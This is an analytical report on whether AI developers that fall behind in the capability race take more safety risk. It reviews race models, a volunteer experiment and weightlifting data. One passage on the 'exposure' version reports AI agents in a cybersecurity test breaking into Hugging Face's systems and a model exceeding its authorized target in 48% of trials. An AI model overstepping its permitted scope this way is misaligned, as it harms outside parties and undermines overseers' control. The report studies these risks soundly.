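# Measuring Race Position to Test Whether Lagging AI Developers Take More Safety Risk

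## What does the claim say, and what would a test of it need?

Companies that train general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, here called developers, compete to release the most capable model. Safety work slows them down. While a developer tests a finished model for dangerous abilities, customers cannot buy it and a rival may release a better one. A common worry about this race is that developers that fall behind take more risks with safety to catch up.

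The claim is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the closest experiment. Volunteers played in pairs and chose each round between Safe development, which was slower, and Unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. This result came from an exploratory analysis, after the data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. The players were also individuals, and companies may act differently.

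### The developers and where they stood in late 2026

Three American developers were at or near the front of the AI race in the autumn of 2026. One was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 with safety as a stated purpose, and it relied on private investment for most of its history. *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81 billion. It still depends on larger technology companies. In October 2026, *Broadcom's reported $42B loan tightens AI's financing loop* (Linford, 2026) described a reported agreement for Broadcom, a chip company, to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for computing capacity, and noted that 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google.

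OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, began as a non-profit in 2015 and later raised money from outside investors. Microsoft was a prominent early investor. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is part of Google and can draw on the company's advertising and cloud revenue.

Several other developers are behind these three. Meta funds its models with advertising revenue from its social networks. Elon Musk's xAI has relied on private investors and Musk's other companies. Mistral, in France, grew with venture capital. In China, Alibaba can draw on its online shopping and cloud businesses, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Z.ai and Moonshot started with investors' money. Several of these developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

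A developer's *race position* is its capability relative to its rivals, by whatever measure. One convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many standard tests, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, up from the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

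The rankings changed again within days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ranks it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the ECI. Google released two more models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third on its own index, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Argon's score of 166 therefore probably understates Google's position by the end of the month.

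### Three versions of the claim

The claim that racing makes developers careless can mean at least three things, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

In the *position* version of the claim, the developers furthest behind take the most risk because they feel that they can't delay for another month of testing, as the leader can. The same reasoning appears in writing about states, where "the AI race" usually means the one between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

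In the *closeness* version of the claim, every developer takes more risk when the race is tight, whoever is ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the mechanism as a collective action problem. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, the others follow, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would like while their relative positions hardly change. A similar process may have weakened developers' promises to pause work if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these promises, according to the expert reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. All four companies moved in the same direction, which fits the closeness version better than the position version, but it would also fit if each company had separately found its promise hard to keep.

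On the *exposure* version, the leader runs the most risk because it meets new dangers first. Nobody has seen what a model at the frontier (the highest capability any model has reached at a given date) will do, so nobody knows which tests to give it. A possible example is the July 2026 break-in, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR published an investigation in August. OpenAI afterwards built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its older model GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it uses in its products, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Any developer that reaches the same capability later can start with that lesson.

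A follower can gain considerable time. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. But the claim about exposure covers only unfamiliar dangers, so a model that arrives second can still do harm. In an offline experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Its developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

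A small example shows how far apart the three versions are. Developer A leads and developer B trails by a *capability gap* of *g* points, the difference between the scores of their best models on the same date. A stays in front throughout, while B closes the gap from 10 points to 1. Let *R* be the safety risk each developer runs, on an invented scale where *R* is 20 when the gap is zero and each point of gap changes it by 1. Then:

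- Position: *R*<sub>A</sub> = 20 and *R*<sub>B</sub> = 20 + *g*
- Closeness: *R*<sub>A</sub> = *R*<sub>B</sub> = 20 − *g*
- Exposure: *R*<sub>A</sub> = 20 and *R*<sub>B</sub> = 20 − *g*

| Version | A's risk as the gap closes | B's risk as the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 20 → 20 | 30 → 21 |
| Closeness | 10 → 19 | 10 → 19 |
| Exposure | 20 → 20 | 10 → 19 |

Only the position version predicts that B will take less safety risk as it catches up. If B's risk rises instead, that would suggest closeness if the leader, A, also starts cutting corners as B approaches, or exposure if A carries on as before.

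All three could be true together. If their strengths are *β* (position), *γ* (closeness) and *δ* (exposure), the equations become *R*<sub>A</sub> = 20 − *γg* and *R*<sub>B</sub> = 20 + (*β* − *γ* − *δ*)*g*. Observing A gives *γ*, but observing B then gives only the difference *β* − *δ*, so a strong position effect and an equally strong exposure effect would cancel out. We can tell these two effects apart by defining risk in a way that separates how careful a developer is from how dangerous its situation is. More data on the same two quantities would still give only *β* − *δ*.

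### What a test needs

The position version is the one in the common claim, and a test of it needs four things.

A test of the claim needs a measure of each developer's position in the race. Two candidates are the capability gap and *lag*, the number of months since the frontier was where the developer's best model is now. The choice matters because different measures put different developers ahead. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the ECI, it also led in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a new benchmark of high-value professional work by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). About a week earlier, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*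 (2026) had ranked the same model second to Fable 5.2. If the theory is about fear of losing, the relevant measure is the one the developer's own managers watch, and outsiders may not know which that is.

A test of the claim needs a separate measure of *safety risk-taking*, which means choosing less testing, weaker safeguards or earlier release than the danger of a model calls for. To *operationalize* that notion is to turn it into something a researcher can count or grade, such as days of outside testing before release. As the equations above showed, the measure has to take the model's danger into account. If two developers test for the same number of weeks, the one with the more dangerous model is taking more risk. A count of accidents is unsuitable because it mixes carelessness with exposure. The measure must also exclude capability. A researcher who scored developers partly on how well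 their models resist attack, for instance, might give the leaders credit for having better models.

A test also needs to establish time order, because the claim is that a developer falls behind first and takes more risk afterwards. Influence can also run the other way, and *reverse causation* here means that caution makes a developer look behind. Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon comes close to demonstrating this. The model took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google made it generally available on 10 November, nearly two weeks after giving it to selected cybersecurity defenders. Fable 5.2, which scores higher on the same index, had come out the day before, so Carbon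 would never have been first in a ranking restricted to publicly released models. If the staged release was a safety measure, and giving defenders a head start suggests that it was at least partly one, then Google's caution kept it from leading such a ranking.

The same dates could also mislead a researcher in the opposite direction, by making Google look like a lagging developer that rushed a release. Google opened Carbon to everyone one day after a rival overtook it, but it had announced the model in October, and one day is very little time to abandon a testing plan.

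In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to choose Unsafe more often when they were behind, but the researchers could see this only by following play round by round. Comparing winners with losers at the end would have suggested the opposite, even with every move recorded, because winners had tended to choose Unsafe more often. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps and Safe only 1, so taking risks helped players get ahead. Reverse causation tends to hide a position effect among developers too, because it puts cautious companies at the back. A finding of no link between position and safety would therefore be weak evidence against a position effect unless the researcher had recorded position first and conduct later.

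Last, a test needs to account for *confounders*, which are factors that affect both race position and safety and so can create a false link between them. Money is the obvious one, because it buys the computing power that moves a developer up the rankings and also pays for safety staff. A poor developer may then be both behind and careless, even if being behind didn't make it careless. The form of funding may matter as much as the amount. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that public companies, under pressure to show investors progress every quarter, have little room for safety work that takes months or years. Size and founding culture may also be confounders. For example, a company whose founders left a rival over safety may do more safety testing than others, whatever its position in the race.

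Comparing a developer with its own past removes some of this, since its founders stay the same while its position changes. A developer's position can change a lot even when it does nothing. Between 23 October and 11 November 2026, the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and the top of the ECI grew from 3 points to 8, entirely because Anthropic released a new model. But other things about a developer can change at the same time. Anthropic took the ECI lead on 9 November and was a listed company by the end of the month. If its safety practices change in 2027, either its new position or its new shareholders could be the reason. There are also few other companies to compare it with. The AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute has experts grade developers' safety practices, covers nine.

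### What depends on the answer

Each explanation calls for a different response from regulators. If position drives risk-taking, regulators would need to watch the lagging developers most closely, especially in the weeks after a rival pulls ahead. If closeness drives it, singling out one company would help little, and the remedy would have to slow the whole field or ease the pressure on it. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend something like this when they urge policymakers to reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, although the finding in their title is about position. If exposure drives it, regulators would have reason to concentrate outside testers on whichever developer is about to release the most capable model.

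If funding is what leads developers to take more safety risk, race position is the wrong thing to track. Linford reports that four US senators filed a bill in November 2026 that would make listed companies disclose AI risks. Such a rule applies to a company because it has public shareholders, whatever its rank. If the cause is founding culture, regulators would need to look at boards, charters and the people who hold power inside the company. These policies can conflict in practice. A regulator with a small staff who watched only the laggards would have missed Anthropic in November 2026, when it took the lead and acquired public shareholders.

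## Why would being behind change how much risk a developer takes?

Cutting safety work improves a developer's chance of winning the race but makes winning worth less, because its model is more likely to cause a disaster. That drawback matters less to a developer that will probably lose anyway. Suppose a shortcut adds ten percentage points to the chance that a developer's model causes a disaster if it wins. The shortcut then adds nine points to the overall chance of disaster for a leader with a 90% chance of winning, but only one point for a laggard with a 10% chance. This difference is the main theoretical reason to expect the laggard to take more risk.

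But the benefit of a shortcut also depends on position. Saving three weeks is worth a lot to a developer two weeks behind and very little to one a year behind.

Researchers have built formal models of races to weigh these costs and benefits. Each model has players, choices and payoffs, and researchers look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own. The models' predictions about laggards differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about whether a laggard can still win and whether it can cause a disaster without winning.

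### The size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

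A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. *Enmity*, *e*, is how much the teams mind losing to each other, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
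- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Safety cannot go above 1 in any of these cases.

Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1. Team A has a capability of 0.9, and team B improves from 0.6 to 0.8.

| What the teams know | A's safety as B catches up | B's safety as B catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
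| Their own capability | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Both capabilities | 0.30 → 0.10 | 0 → 0 |

When both capabilities are public, B would rather drop every precaution than lose, which gives it a score of 0.6. A, with a capability of 0.9, can then keep at most 0.3 of safety, because any more would put its score below 0.6. Once B reaches 0.8, A can keep at most 0.1. The chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90% even though A leads throughout. This is the closeness version of the claim, in which a narrower gap leads to more risk. If enmity were lower, at *e* = 0.5, A's safety would start at 0.6 instead of 0.3.

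When each team knows only its own capability, B takes less risk as it catches up and A's risk-taking stays the same, both of which the position version predicts. But A wins in every row of the table, and only the winner can cause a disaster, so B's risk-taking never causes one. The result about danger is therefore about how far ahead the leader is. The public-information case is probably closest to the real race, since developers publish test scores, although they can keep unreleased models secret.

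Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to two assumptions in the model by Armstrong and colleagues: that a team with a tiny advantage is certain to win, and that the losers' safety doesn't matter. In practice, luck plays a part, and a losing developer's AI can also do harm. In the paper's two-player model, a lead only raises the chance of winning, and the risk of disaster depends on the safety of both the winner and the loser.

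Emery and colleagues find that laggards tend to cut more corners than leaders, so the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety counts for more. Each player also has a reason to leave safety to the other, since both benefit from it. But players compete less if they learn that they are far apart, which the journal version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also finds. A laggard may therefore take more risk than the leader, while both take less than they would in a close race.

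### When does a laggard gamble?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft about races between states, has the model that bears most directly on the position version. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every round. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

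In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and also more likely to cause a disaster. Both states get a payoff of −1 in a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*. Losing is always better than a disaster, so *e* is below 1.

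A simplified calculation shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose a state at level 1 is sure to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −*e*. If it uses its technology now, it causes a disaster with probability *δ*. With probability *σ* nothing happens and it loses later, and otherwise it wins. The attempt is worth −*δ* − *σe*, which is better than waiting when

*δ* < *e*(1 − *σ*).

A laggard gambles if it hates losing enough and its inferior technology has a good enough chance of settling the race. In one of the paper's examples, *e* is 0.3 and 1 − *σ* is 0.5, so under this rule the laggard gambles at any disaster risk below 15%. In the full model, which includes later rounds and the leader's choices, the limit is about 17%.

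Catching up can make the same state more careful. At level 2 it can still build what it could build at level 1, and it understands that version better. Stafford and colleagues give an example in which using the most powerful available version carries an 11% risk of disaster and using the weaker one carries 1%. If enmity is strong and the weaker version is reasonably effective, a laggard accepts the 11% risk, but once it draws level it uses the weaker version and accepts only 1%.

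This result holds only if the trade-off between safety and performance is moderate. If the powerful version is too dangerous, the laggard won't use it. If it is only slightly more dangerous than the weaker version, states that are level with their rivals will use it too, so catching up no longer makes a laggard more careful in the same way.

The effect reverses when enmity is weaker or the laggard's technology is less effective. The laggard then waits until it has caught up, and the race becomes more dangerous when it does. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, those level with each other don't need to cheat, and those a little way behind cut corners because they can win only by cheating. The most dangerous laggard may also make the leader more reckless, because winning now removes the chance that the laggard causes a disaster later.

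Companies differ from states, but some of the results carry over. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when an accident harms only the state that caused it, and when there are more than two competitors. For an AI developer, enmity would correspond to how badly it wants to avoid losing. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost might gamble when a company with another profitable business would wait.

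Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that a gap can make a laggard reckless, but their laggard never gives up. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability) or to pause. The winner causes a catastrophe with probability 15% if it raced and 0% if it paused. The leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice is

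*P* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/*σ*</sup>),

where Δ is its lead and *σ* is now uncertainty about the technology. The *e* in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity.

Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −3. With *σ* = 0.1 and no gap, each state does best by pausing if the other pauses and racing if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. With a lead of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and it does better by pausing even if the laggard races. But if the leader pauses, the laggard does better by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. After accounting for the risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.15 to the laggard, compared with 0.12 for pausing.

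In this model, a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to race. At equal capability, each state will join a pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a laggard that trails by 0.2, that threshold is 3.6, and it approaches 4.2 as the gap grows. The laggard keeps racing because trying has no downside for it unless it wins. A real developer that is far behind has to pay for its computing power whether or not it wins, and its failed attempts can still do harm.

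### When only the frontier is dangerous

A laggard can also move faster without adding any risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable company passes this threshold, and more likely the further it goes beyond it. Each company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does, until a disaster ends both companies' profits.

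There are two main patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both companies always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, the follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader may never pause. If the companies are level and not too far above the threshold, they pause together and then advance at the same speed as safety.

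In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half of full speed. The leader starts at the threshold, 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader slows to half speed, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and both continue at half speed with no risk of disaster. The follower raced because it was behind, but it stayed below the threshold until it caught up.

This cooperation breaks down if the leader expects the follower to keep racing after it catches up. In the same example, slowing down would then be worth 0.3396 to the leader, less than the 0.3448 from racing from the start. Whether companies can sustain a joint pause or constant racing depends on the *effective hazard*, a measure of how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it falls with its rival's.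 If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), companies that start level on the threshold can't sustain a joint pause. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is not an equilibrium. Between these limits, either pattern can hold. In the example, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them.

The model fits the exposure version, but its companies choose only how fast to develop. The follower cannot skip tests or weaken safeguards, so the model can't show whether being behind would lead it to do so. A researcher who counted fast releases as risk-taking would wrongly classify this follower as reckless.

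Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that hide their newest models until release. If the delay between building and releasing a model is *L*, a company can secretly race for that long and gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices, where *g* is the speed of a company that chooses safety, as a fraction of full speed. With a six-month delay and *g* = 1/2, the hidden lead is three months of full-speed progress. A long enough delay can make cooperation impossible. The delay also means that a company may react to an outdated race position.

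*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, makes a similar assumption about danger. In its model, a company that stops developing can never restart, and only the more advanced company's technology affects the chance of disaster. If one company stops, the other has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would, because a capable rival makes further progress more valuable. The size of the stopped company's lag matters only because it affects the other company's profits.

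### Races in which rank plays no part

In other models, competition makes companies less safe even when none is behind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If the same total resources are spread across more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

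When more than a certain number of companies compete, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, but they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every company more resources always speeds up the race, but it raises the risk of catastrophe only above a certain number of companies. Below that number, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety because each company can spend more on safety as well as on speed. This is one way funding could be a confounder.

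*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition for the prize adds to the danger of catastrophe. In its illustrative scenario, three identical companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each gains by finishing first but takes into account only part of the danger its speed creates. The period of fastest progress lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule sets the same research share for all of them. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race, which is an input to the model rather than a finding, and about 4% under the common rule.

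If Gan removes competition for the prize first, more than 90% of the gap between the two catastrophe probabilities disappears. The same happens in an idealised open-source world where companies publish every advance at once, because nobody can get ahead and each company bears the full danger of its own research. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only partway, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

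In an older family of models, position changes during the race, but teams respond to their rivals' corner-cutting rather than to their own position. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), each team chooses SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. UNSAFE is faster and earns a larger share of each round's profits, but it can cause a disaster that wipes out the team's gains, and the team may also be caught and earn nothing. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds that SAFE teams may switch to UNSAFE when they realise their rivals are cutting corners, to avoid falling further behind.

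A rival's conduct triggers this switch. Conduct is easy to confuse with position because careless rivals tend to pull ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found that the players in their experiment responded to both. A study of real developers would need to record how far behind each developer was and what it knew about its rivals' safety practices.

### Why might a laggard take less risk?

A laggard can copy safety methods that the leaders have already worked out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a simple model by Carlsmith in which each developer has a *safety range*, the highest capability it can handle safely. If leaders publish their methods, a laggard's safety range may extend well above the capability of its own models. But methods can be secret or expensive, and a laggard with few safety staff may be unable to use them.

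Copying a safety method can even backfire. In the example by Stafford and colleagues with a 17% limit, a laggard that faces an 18% risk of disaster can hold back. If it copies a method that lowers the risk to 16%, it starts to gamble. The total danger may then be higher because the laggard now uses the safer technology. A large enough improvement in safety would still reduce the total danger.

A laggard's models are also usually less dangerous because they are less capable. In Gan's scenario, each unit of progress is about nine times as dangerous at the end of the race as at the start. Progress in the scenario is so fast by the end that a company three months behind would be only about halfway through the race, where each unit of progress is about a third as dangerous as at the end.

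A developer with a less dangerous model isn't necessarily being careful, because safety risk-taking is judged relative to how dangerous the model is. A laggard that does half as much testing as the leader, on a model a third as dangerous, may be taking less risk. If it does no testing, it may be taking more risk than the leader, even if its model is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Some laggards may have given up on winning. Stafford and colleagues note that in earlier models of patent races, a large gap can also discourage the follower. Such a developer might stop chasing the frontier and sell cheap or specialised AI models instead. It would then have no reason to gamble on overtaking the leader, but it could still cut safety to beat other developers in that market. The risk it takes might then depend more on its distance from its nearest rival than on its distance from the frontier.

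Finally, a laggard can learn from the leader's release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that can release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. An early release reveals whether the system is safe, and the rival also learns something about its own system because the two are similar. When private testing is unreliable, a company may prefer to let its rival go first. But both may release too early if the advantage of being first is large enough. The companies start out equal, so a follower in this model has chosen to wait, whereas a developer that is behind in capability may have no choice.

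These arguments suggest that risk-taking may be low for a developer that is level with the leader, highest for one that is behind but can still win, and low again for one that has no chance. This hump shape isn't certain, since a very close race can also be dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If the hump is real, a straight line fitted to the data could show no effect even though position mattered a great deal. A test would therefore need developers at several distances from the frontier, and some way to judge which of them still believed they could win.

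In the table below, a plus sign means a wider gap leads the developer to take more risk, and a minus sign means a wider gap leads the developer to take less.

| Model | Relevant variable | Predicted sign as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known | A team's own capability | Laggard +, but it never wins |
| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known | The leader's lead over the second team | Leader − |
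| Emery and colleagues, all capabilities known | The gap, and how much a small lead matters | Both − when far apart, though laggards tend to take more risk than leaders |
| Stafford and colleagues, strong enmity and a capable laggard | Difference in knowledge | Laggard + |
| Stafford and colleagues, moderate enmity or a weak laggard | Difference in knowledge | Laggard − |
| Roussel and colleagues | The leader's chance of winning | Laggard +, leader − |
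| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing profile | The frontier's distance above the safety threshold | Laggard 0: it races but adds no danger while behind |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Number of companies and resources of each | None; more companies raise the risk |
| Gan | Number of companies and competition for the prize | None; the companies are identical |
| *To regulate or not* | Whether rivals are seen to cut corners | None from the gap alone |
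| Choi and colleagues | Order of release | None from capability; a company that waits can learn from its rival |

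## Do people and firms in other races take more risk when they are behind?

Sometimes they do, although the evidence is weaker for companies than for individuals. The best evidence comes from weightlifting, where athletes a few places behind the leader attempt heavier weights. The evidence from a simulated AI race is less clear. Studies of companies and scientists show that trailing firms can innovate more and that competition can make people rush, but they don't show that being behind makes anyone less careful. None of these studies tests the exposure version of the claim, which is about new dangers at the frontier.

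### A simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited volunteers online and told them they represented rival companies racing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Paired players could see each other's progress and previous choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

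The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the rival chose, but it risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

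The researchers preregistered two main predictions, that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing earlier results, they did so 64% of the time.

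The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions, using a logistic regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds of choosing Unsafe. They measured position as a player's lead in steps after the previous round, which is negative when the player is behind. A negative coefficient on the lead therefore means that the odds of choosing Unsafe were higher for players who were further behind. In the model that accounts for a player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.296 with a *p*-value of 0.048, so a result at least this strong would occur about 5% of the time if position made no difference. Without the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and the *p*-value is 0.113, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

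A coefficient of −0.296 means that a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind. But this applies only if both players chose Safe in the previous round. The regression includes interactions, which let the effect of position depend on what the players just did. The interaction between a player's lead and its own Unsafe choice is +0.466, large enough to reverse the effect. Adding up the coefficients gives the following:

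| Choices in the previous round | Effect of a one-step lead on the log-odds of Unsafe | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind, if it is 50% when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 57% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 46% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 45% |

The claim that being behind leads players to choose Unsafe therefore fits those who had just chosen Safe, and mainly those whose rivals had too. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to choose it again when they were behind. When the researchers left out the interactions, the coefficient on the lead was slightly positive, at 0.065 with the first-round choice included and 0.106 without it, but neither was significant at the usual standard. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is stronger than these results justify.

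The measure of position also has a problem. All players started level, so a player's lead was always half the number of extra Unsafe choices they had made. A player who was one step behind had a rival who had chosen Unsafe two more times, which makes it hard to separate a reaction to being behind from a reaction to a reckless rival. For the same reason, the higher rate of Unsafe choices among winners follows from the rules and is not evidence of why they chose Unsafe.

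Reverse causation could also hide a real effect of position, because players who like taking risks tend to get ahead. Accounting for the first-round choice removes some of this bias, which may be why the coefficient is more negative in that model. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

Even a clear effect would have two possible explanations. A player who was behind might have chosen Unsafe to catch up, or might have given up on winning and wanted the extra 1.4 points. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. An AI developer that has fallen behind, by contrast, can still cause an accident.

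A rival's conduct had a clearer effect. A player who was level with the rival and had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both had chosen Safe would have had about a 65% chance if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead (*p* = 0.002). This resembles the mechanism behind the closeness version, in which one company cuts its safety testing and others follow. But the researchers didn't test whether a narrow gap made both players less careful. Their simplified model of the game, in which players respond only to a rival's last move and never to their position, roughly reproduced the differences between the three risk groups.

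In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the stakes were a few pounds, each player had one rival, and a setback hurt nobody else. An AI developer has several rivals and far more money at stake, and much of the harm from an accident could fall on the public. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this kind of harm. People may be more careful when their mistakes could hurt others, or less careful because others would bear the harm.

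### Athletes who know their rank

In weightlifting, researchers can observe the risk an athlete chooses separately from the result, because the athlete publicly announces the weight before each of six attempts. A heavier weight earns a better score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses these announcements to study 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

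The researchers measured position as an athlete's rank after the previous attempt. An athlete's best and worst ranks during a competition differed by 6.4 places on average, so the researchers could compare athletes with themselves at different ranks on the same day. Differences in talent or training therefore could not explain the results.

Athletes took more risk when they were behind, unless they were far behind. In sixth place, they announced weights at least 1.8 kg heavier than they would have in first place, about half of the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank further down the ranking, and athletes below 17th place took about as much risk as the leader. Some of the theory predicts this hump shape.

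The prizes seem to matter more than rank. The largest jumps in risk-taking were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where the medals stop. If AI developers behave the same way, a researcher would need to know what each one is trying to win. A developer might care less about reaching the frontier than about staying on large customers' shortlists.

The distance to the nearest rivals mattered too. Compared with when both rivals were close, athletes announced 1.2 kg more when the competitor ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true. They also took more risk when many others had similar scores, whatever their rank. The study supports both the position and closeness versions of the claim. It also shows that researchers can separate the two effects when they have enough competitors and a direct measure of risk.

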